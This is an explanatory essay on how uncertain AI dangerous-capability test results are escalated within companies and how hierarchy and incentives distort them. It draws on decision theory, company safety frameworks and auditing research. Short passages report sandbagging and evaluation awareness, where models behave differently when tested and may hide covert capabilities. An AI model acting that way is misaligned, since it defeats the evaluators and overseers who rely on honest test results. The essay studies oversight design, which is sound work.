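# How uncertain AI safety test results are escalated, and how hierarchy distorts them

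## What is an uncertain safety test result, and who decides what it means?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour before release, and often before their own staff start to use them. The tester, who may be a person or another AI system, runs a test or reads its results and reports to superiors, who range from a team lead to the board. In a supervised safety audit, a superior reviews the tester's finding before it counts. There is little to argue about when a result is a clear pass or a clear failure, but many results are neither.

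In an invented but ordinary case, a company requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve half of a pool of professional hacking exercises. This is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's own rules call for more protection. A tester draws 20 exercises from the pool and gives the model one attempt at each. It solves nine, or 45 per cent. She sees from the logs that in three of the eleven failures the model had found the security flaw but stopped early or gave its answer in the wrong format. She suspects that a little more work on the set-up would have turned all three into successes, raising the score to 60 per cent. The result is ambiguous because it fits both a safe and an unsafe reading of the model, and she has to decide what to report.

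### Why one score can support two readings

Twenty exercises give only a rough estimate of how much of the pool the model can solve. If they are a fair sample of the pool, the 95 per cent confidence interval around nine successes runs from about 26 to 66 per cent. A model that can solve exactly half the pool would score nine or fewer about 41 times in 100, and one that can solve 60 per cent would do so about 13 times in 100. With 200 exercises and the same 45 per cent solved, the interval would narrow to roughly 38 to 52 per cent, which would still include the threshold.

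Chance can raise or lower a model's test score, while weak elicitation lowers it. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, by giving it tools, good instructions and enough attempts, and by using a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out its rules for severe risks, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because people keep finding better techniques.

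*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects cases in which a second try changed a score by a large amount. On one set of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised performance from 5 to 100 per cent with better elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 once it counted several attempts. Anthropic got 0.21 from its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of research-engineering tasks where METR, an independent evaluation group, had got 0.51. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these examples, so they don't show how often scores change this much. He adds that the Meta model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's argument for its safety was still wrong.

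A test result can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and an attacker can usually try again. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because it thought developers could easily improve a model that had got that far. Anthropic's public page for its safety policy (2026) also includes a 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated the models' abilities was low.

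The test itself can also make a result uncertain. A model looks weaker than it is if the marking script rejects correct answers, and stronger if the solutions leaked into its training data. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called one of its biology tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, it later reported that its Claude 4 models were below the threshold and did not mention the earlier warning. Flawed tests can also exaggerate danger. One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that very high thresholds are probably necessary because current tests leave out the long memory and continual learning that much real work needs, so a strong score may overstate what the model can do in practice.

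A model may also recognise the test. OpenAI uses "sandbagging" to mean a model's ability and tendency to perform very differently in an evaluation than under real conditions. Running 200 exercises instead of 20 does not correct for this, because the same distortion affects all of them. OpenAI proposes using a form of elicitation that overcomes the problem or, if that fails, a cautious upper estimate of the true score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two related limits of the company's safety case: evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and its models may have stronger covert capabilities.

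Better tests would remove some of these doubts, but they would not settle what to compare the score with. The threshold in the invented case was a number, whereas real thresholds are mostly written descriptions. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology covers a model that can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. For AI self-improvement, "High" means an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI also sets indicative thresholds, which are test scores it chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed the described threshold. The decision about whether it has also rests on what the company calls holistic judgment, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) points out that the framework contains no details of the tests.

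Anthropic is more candid about the difficulty. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the counterpart to OpenAI's framework, it writes that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its threshold for automated research includes figures, such as a doubling of the rate of AI progress, but someone must still judge whether automation plausibly caused the doubling. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company recognizes that, with such flexibility, developers may differ a great deal on what makes a good risk assessment. Employees of the same company may differ too. A company can settle such disagreements with a precautionary default, a rule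 that treats a threshold as reached when testing cannot rule it out; without one, someone has to interpret the threshold's wording.

### What the tester can do with it

The tester can approve, reject or escalate. Approving means reporting that the model is below the threshold and letting the work continue. If the model is actually dangerous, this is a missed hazard, meaning a real danger that someone approved or never reported.

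Rejection can mean blocking the model or discarding the result. The tester can block the model without asking anyone to review the finding, and if the model turns out to be safe in the respect she tested, she has raised a false alarm. Or she can decide that a broken answer format makes the run void, remove the 45 per cent from the report, and leave the model alone. Sometimes that is rigorous, but a tester can use the same grounds to discard a run in which the model did worryingly well. Unless somebody repeats the test, development then carries on as if nobody had run it.

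Escalating means passing an unresolved finding, with its uncertainty stated, to someone with more authority or information. A tester escalates when she reports "nine of 20, three doubtful failures, perhaps 60 per cent with a better set-up" to her superiors. If she reports only "45 per cent, below threshold", she has in effect approved the model, regardless of how the form labels her decision. Both choices have drawbacks, and escalating takes superiors' time and may delay a launch.

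Senior decision-makers may also seek more evidence before reaching a verdict. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. It then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations, and announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that the model met the threshold.

### The route from tester to board

At OpenAI, escalation begins with a Capabilities Report. Staff run automated tests on every model that the framework covers and compile the scores into the report, together with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". The three doubtful failures belong among those observations, and if the tester leaves them out, nobody more senior has a reason to ask about them.

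The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or recommend a "deep dive", which may mean consulting experts, having them attack the model, or commissioning a laboratory study. When the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend no further action. The rules therefore allow a score of 45 per cent, reported on its own, to end the review.

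The group advises on deployment, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes all final decisions about it, including whether to launch and whether to accept the remaining risk. He can also act without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The group does have the final say on some matters, such as whether the framework covers a model.

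The board sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, had the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee that year, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025). Keeping Altman off the committee has some value because the board is the only body in this chain with power over his decision. But the board hears about uncertain test results mostly through him and his appointees.

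These rules date from April 2025 and may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was writing a new version. The status of the preparedness team, at the lower end of the chain, is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI said it remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

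Anthropic revises its policy more often, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, is the fifth text of that year. The policy's central document is the Risk Report, in which the company assesses whether the benefits of its models justify the risks of training and deploying them. A test finding reaches the company's leaders as one piece of evidence in that assessment. Internal feedback on the report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for the policy, who give final approval. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant as a counterweight to the shareholders, then receive the approved report and the feedback. This description comes from Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, a news site's account and a weaker source than the policy itself. It covers version 3.0, which Anthropic has since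 revised four times.

So two executives usually decide, and the board and the Trust learn of the decision. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes an exception. The board and the Trust must approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Since version 3.2 (April 2026), the Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it receives regular briefings.

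People who have a formal power may not use it. When Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after a missed revenue target. The same doubt applies lower in the hierarchy, where people have less power and the person who read the logs ranks well below those who decide.

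### Pressure, voice and silence

Obedience pressure is pressure from a superior's instruction or known wish. A tester may feel it without being threatened, just from knowing that her superior wants the model released on Friday. Researchers who study organisations call raising a concern with superiors "voice" and withholding it "silence". In the invented case, the tester could be silent without saying anything false, by accurately reporting the 45 per cent and leaving out the three failures.

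No single established literature covers this subject, so the evidence comes from several fields. Research on financial auditing examines how junior staff judge unclear evidence under a manager's supervision. Psychologists have run experiments on obedience and conformity, and organisational researchers have studied when employees speak up or stay silent. Investigations of spaceflight accidents trace what happened to engineers' warnings, and regulated industries have long experience with formal rules for dissent. The material on AI itself consists of the companies' own documents, outside criticism of them, and some experiments in which AI systems take the role of the tester or the superior.

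The findings from other fields apply only partly to AI testing. An auditor compares a company's accounts with standards shared across the profession, but an AI tester often compares a score with a written threshold that her own employer set and can rewrite, as Anthropic did in May 2026 with the one for novel biological weapons. The system she tests may also behave differently after the test.

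## When should a tester pass a result up instead of deciding alone?

Decision theory offers a benchmark for the tester with nine successes out of 20. It comes from work on the "reject option", which lets a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) decline a case it would probably get wrong. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for choosing which cases to decline, given that declining more of them reduces mistakes but leaves more work for someone else. "Rejecting" a case means handing it on, so it corresponds to escalating a test result, not to blocking the AI model.

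The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for handing a case on. The case may be ambiguous, meaning that the available measurements fit more than one answer. More data of the same kind won't help if it all lacks some feature that matters. The case may also be novel, meaning that it is too unlike anything the classifier learned from. AI testers meet both kinds, such as an ambiguous result of nine out of 20, or a model that behaves in a way the test's designers never thought of. In the second case, experience with earlier models is a poor guide.

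### The range in which escalating is cheapest

Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe, L the loss from approving an unsafe model, D the loss from blocking a safe one, and c the cost of escalating, which is mostly the superior's time and the delay. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing and that the superior always finds the truth. On average, approving then costs pL, blocking costs (1 − p)D and escalating costs c. Escalating is cheaper than approving when p is above c/L, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 1 − c/D. The tester should therefore escalate when

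c/L < p < 1 − c/D.

Chow's rule for two categories is the special case in which both mistakes are equally bad. If each mistake has a loss of 1, the rule is to hand on every case with p between c and 1 − c (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) works out a version for unequal mistakes and gives the example of medical diagnosis, where overlooking a disease is usually much worse than a false positive.

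If L = 1000, D = 100 and c = 5, a missed hazard is ten times as bad as a false alarm and 200 times as bad as an escalation. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios affect the decision. With these values, the tester should escalate whenever p is between 0.5 and 95 per cent. If she puts p at 3 per cent, the expected loss is 30 from approving, 97 from blocking and 5 from escalating.

A tester who is 97 per cent sure that a model is safe does better to escalate the result than to approve the model alone, because the expected loss from asking is a sixth of that from approving. She may well think she has nothing to escalate, since approving would be right if she had to decide alone. With these values of L and D, approving has a lower expected loss than blocking until p, the probability that the model is unsafe, reaches about 9 per cent, or D/(L + D).

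The same lopsidedness appears where people can check the answers. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a program that predicts which days the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. In their main scenario, which they also call illustrative, missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as having an expert review a prediction, and a false alarm is three times as bad. An expert should therefore check a prediction of "safe" once its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 per cent, but a prediction of "too warm" only once that chance exceeds 33 per cent.

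Once c reaches LD/(L + D), or about 91 with L and D as above, the range disappears and escalating is never worthwhile. Tortorella tried seven combinations of costs on a set of diabetes diagnoses, and in four of them handing a case on was never worthwhile.

The tester may also be able to learn more at a lower cost than escalating. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) analyses a small AI system that can keep working on a problem or pass it to a larger one. He points out that a rule that only compares finishing alone with handing over immediately ignores the possible value of the next piece of evidence. Suppose that repairing the answer format and rerunning the hacking test costs 1, and that the rerun would flag 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Starting from p = 3 per cent, the tester would escalate if the rerun flagged the model. If it didn't, p would fall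 to about 0.3 per cent and she could approve. This plan costs about 4.6 on average, slightly less than escalating at once. If the rerun cost 2, the plan would no longer save anything, so rerunning the test justifies waiting only when the rerun is informative and its cost is low.

### When the superior can be wrong

Superiors make mistakes too. If the superior catches a share s of unsafe models and wrongly blocks a share f of safe ones, escalating costs

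c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fD.

The second term is the average loss from unsafe models she lets through, and the third is the loss from safe models she blocks. Yu and colleagues use nearly the same expression, but they use one accuracy figure for both kinds of mistake.

If p stays at 3 per cent, but the superior catches 80 per cent of unsafe models and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones, the expected loss from escalating is now 5 + 6 + 9.7 = 20.7, still below the 30 from approving. If she catches only 40 per cent of unsafe models, the loss from escalating rises to 5 + 18 + 9.7 = 32.7, and approving is better. With the other figures unchanged, escalating is better only if she catches more than 49 per cent.

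Weaker review also narrows the range of p in which the tester should escalate. The range runs from 0.5 to 95 per cent with a perfect superior, from about 1.9 to 29 per cent with one who catches 80 per cent of unsafe models, and from about 3.7 to 12 per cent with one who catches 40 per cent. A tester who puts p at 50 per cent loses 50 on average by blocking the model, but 110 by escalating to the better of these two imperfect superiors, who would approve one unsafe model in five. A tester who is fairly sure that a model is dangerous should therefore block it if she has the power to do so. Many testers don't. Where the chief executive makes the final decision on a launch, as at OpenAI, a tester's attempt to block a model is in practice an escalation with a recommendation attached.

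Seniority doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. Yu and colleagues prove that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the program on the cases she receives. In their river data the program was right on about 93 per cent of those cases, so an expert who was right 90 per cent of the time lowered accuracy. A superior in an AI company may likewise be right less often than the tester, because the tester has read the logs and the superior may have read only the report. Reporting the three doubtful failures along with the score should raise the superior's catch rate.

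### What a second reviewer adds

Companies often guard against a superior's mistakes by adding another superior. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed how an organisation's structure affects its errors when everyone in it sometimes accepts bad projects and rejects good ones. They compared two extremes: a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, and a polyarchy, in which approval from any one person is enough.

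Suppose each reviewer passes an unsafe model 20 per cent of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If two reviewers judge independently and both must approve, they pass an unsafe model only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), but false alarms rise from 10 to 19 per cent because either reviewer can block a safe model. If one approval is enough, false alarms fall to 1 per cent, but 36 per cent of unsafe models get through.

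The value of a second review depends on its independence. Suppose that each reviewer, judging alone, would pass 20 per cent of unsafe models, but the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict 80 per cent of the time. An unsafe model that has passed the first review then passes the second with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so the two reviewers together pass 0.2 × 0.84 = 16.8 per cent of unsafe models. The second review has lowered the pass rate by 3.2 percentage points, a fifth of the 16-point reduction that an independent review would have given.

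The table compares these arrangements, using the earlier losses and a cost of 5 for each reviewer. The last row adds a committee of three that decides by majority.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models passed | Safe models blocked | Average cost at p = 3% | Average cost at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% | 20.7 | 34.0 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must approve | 4% | 19% | 29.6 | 31.1 |
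| Two reviewers, both must approve, second copies 80% of the time | 16.8% | 11.8% | 26.5 | 37.4 |
| Two independent reviewers, one approval is enough | 36% | 1% | 21.8 | 46.9 |
| Three independent reviewers, majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% | 20.8 | 27.9 |

At 3 per cent, a second required approval does more harm than good, since most of the models it stops are safe. At 10 per cent, it helps if the second reviewer is independent and does more harm than good if she mostly copies the first. The committee does well in both columns because a majority can overrule one mistaken member in either direction. In a follow-up article, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed committees and counted the hours they use among their drawbacks. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same theory, finds that organisations with a pure hierarchy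 or a pure polyarchy could usually use a better structure.

The committee's advantage also depends on the reviewers being independent, and they can lose that independence without copying anyone. If all three read the same report, and the tester left the doubtful failures out of it, they are likely to make the same mistake. A company that wants independent verdicts would have to show at least one reviewer the logs and record her verdict before she hears the others'. It would take experiments on people and on AI systems to find out how often reviewers copy one another.

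### Why not escalate everything?

Escalating every result would be nearly the safest policy if the superior were perfect and never tired. A missed hazard is so much worse than an escalation that the tester could decide alone only when the probability of a hazard was below 0.5 per cent or above 95 per cent. But c measures the burden of one escalation considered by itself, and a superior who receives hundreds of them will not read the last as carefully as the first.

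*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why organisations ration access to experts. Matching each problem with someone who knows how to solve it takes effort. An organisation can reduce that effort by having ordinary workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass only the exceptional or hard ones to specialists. If workers pass on the easy ones too, specialists have less time for the hard ones. For AI testing, this suggests that testers should settle routine results themselves, such as a score far below the threshold on a test that everyone trusts. The comparison is imperfect because Garicano's specialists know more than the workers who consult them, while a tester's superior may only have more authority.

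Yu and colleagues show that when the number of reviews is fixed, the best policy is to escalate the cases where review saves the most. In the worked example with a perfect superior, escalating a model with a p of 1 per cent saves 5 compared with approving it, and at 3 per cent it saves 25. The saving peaks at 86 when p is about 9 per cent, where the tester would otherwise be torn between approving and blocking. At 50 per cent it falls to 45, because blocking is already a reasonable choice. So when review time is short, the most valuable cases to send up are those that look probably safe but would do a lot of harm if they weren't, rather than those where the tester thinks the odds are even.

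*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated what happens when too much reaches the reviewer. An automated guard scored 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software, and sent the riskier ones to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes until it had done a set number of reviews, called its capacity. Its reliability then fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy was to escalate 72 per cent of the actions, which still let 22 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Escalating everything let 39 per cent through. With a capacity of ten, 56 per cent of the dangerous actions got through under the safest policy, and 69 per cent when everything was escalated.

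Turan is clear that this pattern follows from his assumption that reviewers tire, and no real reviewers took part. The simulation shows how the argument works, but it doesn't measure how many test results a safety committee can handle. An AI company releases few models compared with the actions a coding agent takes in a day, but each model may produce dozens of doubtful results, which tend to arrive together in the weeks before a launch.

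Too many warnings can also make each one less informative. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) analyses the reports that banks must file about possible money laundering. Government agencies use these reports to decide whom to investigate, and fine banks that fail to report. If the fines are too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are barely suspicious, and investigators can learn less even though they receive more reports. An AI company that punished testers for every missed hazard but never for a needless escalation could have the same problem.

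Pressure to report doesn't always have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Perhaps these banks had been reporting too little before. If testers currently escalate too rarely, their superiors may be able to encourage escalation for quite a while before false alarms become the bigger problem.

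### When people disagree about p

All of these calculations start from p, and in AI testing p is disputed. Tortorella warns that Chow's rule requires exact knowledge of the probabilities, which people rarely have. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that once the estimates contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and cases handed on. Given the same nine successes, one honest tester could put p at 2 per cent and another at 40 per cent, depending on how they interpret the doubtful failures.

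With a perfect superior, this disagreement would not matter, since both figures lie well inside the range where the tester should escalate. With the superior who catches 80 per cent of unsafe models, the first tester should escalate and the second should block. An estimate that is too low can lead to the wrong decision even when the superior is perfect. Suppose that p is really 3 per cent but the tester believes it is 0.4 per cent. She approves, and the average loss is 30 instead of 5. If she overestimates p by the same factor and believes it is 22 per cent, she still escalates, so the error does no harm. Someone who wants a launch to go ahead therefore only needs to talk the tester's estimate down below the lower threshold, without persuading her that the model is certainly safe.

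The damage from a consistent bias is easier to see over repeated cases. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove for a similar rule that the average loss rises with the size of the bias, in either direction. Shaikh concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule. A tester is well calibrated if about three in 100 of the models she gives a 3 per cent chance of being unsafe are in fact unsafe.

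Calibration takes feedback, which AI testers seldom get. The river researchers could check every prediction against a thermometer, and had 1,195 days of data to estimate how often the program was wrong. Even so, using their more elaborate estimate of that risk led to a higher loss than using the program's own confidence (0.567 against 0.416 review units a day), although it was slightly better at ranking which predictions would fail. They had to estimate risks close to the 1 per cent threshold, where small errors change the decision. An AI tester has far fewer past models to learn from, and may never find out whether one she approved was unsafe.

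Yu and colleagues use a fallback for novel cases that resembles a precautionary default. When conditions are too unlike those in the training data, the system stops relying on its own estimate and assumes at least a 50 per cent chance of error. An expert then reviews the case if a mistake would cost more than two reviews. When they tried the system at ten other stations, it treated every day as novel and sent every day's case to review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only with reviewers who were always right and had unlimited time.

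People may also agree on the evidence and still disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had an AI system label his 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Overall agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The reviewers were invented, so this figure doesn't measure how much human testers disagree. But the gap came mostly from how much risk each reviewer would tolerate, and further tests of the actions would not have closed it.

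AI systems that do a tester's job also differ in how readily they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight language models how accurate a given kind of prediction was, and measured the accuracy at which each model escalated half of its cases. This was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, and let it reason for longer, the share of its decisions that matched the best policy rose from 65 to 87 per cent. None of the eight is among the strongest models today, and the tasks were things like predicting hotel cancellations, so the thresholds may not carry over to safety testing. It still seems sensible to tell testers, human or AI, how much worse a wrong answer is than an escalation.

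Agreeing on L, D and c could be as hard as agreeing on p. If L were 100,000, to allow for a catastrophe, the lower threshold would fall to 0.005 per cent, and hardly any tester could honestly claim that p was below it. If a superior thinks a missed hazard is no worse than a needless delay, so that L is 100, the threshold rises to 5 per cent and the tester who puts p at 3 per cent should approve. L, D and c are also meant to cover everyone's losses. The tester bears only a small part of these, and she faces private losses that may push her towards a different choice.

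## Why can a quick verdict pay better than escalation?

The tester's own stakes are smaller than the company's, and in different proportions. Suppose she loses 5 for a false alarm, through annoyed colleagues and a worse appraisal, and gains 20 for a correct warning. She loses 100 if her superiors trace a missed hazard to her, but they do so only one time in five, so her average loss from a missed hazard is 20. These numbers are invented, like the company's losses in the earlier example.

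If p is again the probability that the model is unsafe, warning brings her 20p − 5(1 − p) on average, and keeping quiet brings her −20p. Warning is better for her when

p > 5/(5 + 20 + 20) = 11.1 per cent.

If her superiors judge perfectly, the company does better when she escalates at any p above 0.5 per cent. Between that threshold and her own, she does better by approving the model, even though the company would do better if she escalated. At a p of 3 per cent, her average loss is 4.25 if she escalates and 0.6 if she approves. The company's average loss is 5 if she escalates and 30 if she approves.

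Even if superiors traced every missed hazard to her, her threshold would fall only to 4 per cent. Raising the reward for a correct warning from 20 to 100 instead would have the same effect. Cutting the penalty for a false alarm from 5 to 0.2 would lower her threshold to 0.5 per cent and close the gap. The penalty matters so much because, when p is 0.5 per cent, 199 in 200 warnings are false alarms. With no penalty, she would gain by warning about everything, and her superiors would learn nothing from her warnings.

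### What a fruitless investigation costs an auditor

Experiments with financial auditors provide evidence on the false-alarm penalty. Auditors are supposed to investigate "red flags" in a client's accounts, and most red flags have innocent explanations. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, to evaluate a fictional subordinate. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in a replication with the same title, asked 89 seniors from two large firms to do the same.

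The subordinate, Sam, notices that a division's revenue has risen by 7 per cent although its workforce and production space have each shrunk by about 20 per cent. He investigates, as he should, and goes over his time budget. Half of the seniors read that he found revenue booked too early, and the other half read that he found nothing wrong. On a scale from −5 to +5, where 0 means "met expectations", seniors in the replication gave Sam 3.26 on average when he found an error and 1.65 when he didn't, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. In the original study, the averages were 3.18 and 1.69 in the version where Sam had kept his senior moderately informed.

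Both marks are above "met expectations", so the penalty is relative. It can still affect pay and promotion, because audit firms rank staff against their peers when deciding both. In the original study, neither consulting the senior more closely beforehand nor strong support from the client's audit committee removed the penalty. In the replication, a written justification in the budget file made seniors slightly more likely to regard the extra hours as a normal cost, but the mark for a fruitless search was almost the same with the justification (1.67) as without it (1.63).

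Neither experiment included a Sam who ignored the red flag, so they don't show that he would have been rated higher for ignoring it. They show that seniors rate the same decision differently depending on how it turns out. This effect may be milder or harsher for an AI tester. Some AI companies publish striking findings about their own models, so a correct warning could benefit the tester more than finding an accounting error benefits Sam. But an audit investigation usually ends with an answer, whereas a doubtful hacking score may never be resolved, and then the tester's superiors decide whether to call it a false alarm.

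### Rewards that backfire

*Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2022) used three experiments to test the obvious remedy, which is to reward justified investigations that find nothing. It found that a single reward can make auditors less sceptical afterwards.

The first experiment used 112 audit seniors. They read that they had recently run over budget on an investigation that turned up nothing, and that their manager had rated this work either "exceeded expectations" (the reward) or "met expectations". They then checked a division whose sales had grown by 9 per cent while measures such as its number of customers had fallen by 1, 21 or 41 per cent. According to an earlier working paper by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 35 per cent of the unrewarded auditors asked for more work when the red flag was minor and 70 per cent when it was severe. The rewarded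 auditors asked for more work about equally often however severe the red flag was, and only 44 per cent did so when it was severe. They noticed that the evidence was bad but were less willing than the unrewarded auditors to act on it or tell their manager.

The researchers think auditors see such a reward as luck that is unlikely to be repeated. In this account, the reward puts them ahead of their peers, and they avoid investigating again because another fruitless investigation could lose them that position. The evidence for this is moderate. Each percentage comes from only about 18 people, and the working paper found no overall difference between rewarded and unrewarded auditors across the three levels of red flag.

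The other two experiments suggest that auditors learn this caution at work. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) reports that in the second, 36 professionals reacted like those in the first, but 52 accounting graduate students followed up more red flags after a reward. In the third, which involved 71 students, the increase was larger among the half who were told that their supervisor consistently supported justified investigations. Since the students already responded well to rewards, this doesn't show that a supportive supervisor can undo the habits of experienced staff.

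Superiors have incentives too. In a survey of 127 audit supervisors, also in the working paper, those who expected their own bosses to reward them for a subordinate's justified but fruitless investigation rated that subordinate higher. If the same is true in an AI company, whether a team lead keeps her promise to welcome false alarms will depend partly on how her own superiors treat her when she passes one on.

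### Signing off to save time

A tester who is short of time can also avoid a dilemma by doing less testing. If she never reads the logs of the eleven failed exercises, she has no doubtful failures to report. The nearest equivalent in auditing is premature sign-off, which means marking a step as complete without finishing it.

Surveys give very different estimates of how common premature sign-off is. *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002) cites one survey in which 58 per cent of auditors had done it at some point in their careers, and another in which 78 per cent had done it in the past year. In a third, of 150 junior staff, 21 per cent admitted to it, but 43 per cent had failed to pursue questionable items and 60 per cent had accepted a weak explanation from a client. Firms dismissed people for premature sign-off, whereas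 the other two lapses led only to a talk with a superior. An AI tester who accepts "the answer format was broken" without checking is closer to these milder, more common lapses.

The 58 per cent figure comes from a survey of 409 auditors and counts those who had ever signed off a step prematurely. *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, which appears to report the same survey, found that 85 per cent did it rarely, very rarely or never. The most common reasons were that the step seemed inessential and that time was short. Senior staff appeared the most likely to do it, usually because they thought the risk was low. That is a judgment about p, and the person making it saves time if p is small.

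Time pressure doesn't always lead people to skip work. Arnold and colleagues gave an invented case to 200 managers and partners at four large firms in seven European countries. The respondents thought that an auditor with a history of missing time budgets would be more likely to under-report his hours, but no more likely to sign off prematurely. *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022) surveyed 145 auditors at Britain's four largest firms. These auditors believed they shouldn't under-report their hours, but knowingly did so when budgets were tight, partly by working in their own time.

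Unreported overtime protects the quality of the current audit but harms later ones, because planners who see only the official hours conclude that the time budget was sufficient and set the next one just as tight. The same could happen if an AI tester repairs a test set-up over the weekend and doesn't mention it. Her superiors would conclude that a week is enough for the test, and the next test could suffer if her successor doesn't also work a weekend.

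### Why a company has to pay for bad news

Even a company that wants early warnings may find them expensive. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) analyses an employee who works carefully or carelessly on a project, then privately learns how likely it is to succeed. His boss can't observe his effort, so she pays him a bonus if the project succeeds. He can tell her what he has learned, and she can cancel the project.

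If the boss can use an employee's warning without affecting the project's outcome, she doesn't have to pay him extra to be honest. For example, she might license another firm's technology in case the project fails. The project still runs, so its result is still evidence of how well he worked, and his pay doesn't depend on what he told her.

Cancelling a project changes this, because the employee loses his chance of a bonus for success. If the bonus is 100 and he puts the chance of success at 20 per cent, he can expect 20 from keeping quiet and nothing from an unpaid warning. So the boss must pay for warnings. If she wants to cancel every project with less than a 30 per cent chance, she should pay 30 for a warning. An employee who sees a 20 per cent chance will then speak up, and one who sees a 40 per cent chance will carry on. The best contract pays most for success, less for a warning, and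 least for a failure without a warning.

These payments weaken the incentive to work, because a careless employee has more bad projects to warn about. Suppose that, for the employee, the effort of careful work is equivalent to losing 1 in pay. Suppose also that careful work raises the average chance of success from one half to two thirds, and cuts the share of projects with a less than even chance from 50 to 25 per cent. For one simple distribution with these properties, Levitt and Snyder's formulas imply that a boss who never cancels can get careful work with a success bonus of 6, and pays 4 on average. A boss who cancels every project with a less than even chance must offer 12 for success and 6 for a warning, and pays 8.5 on average.

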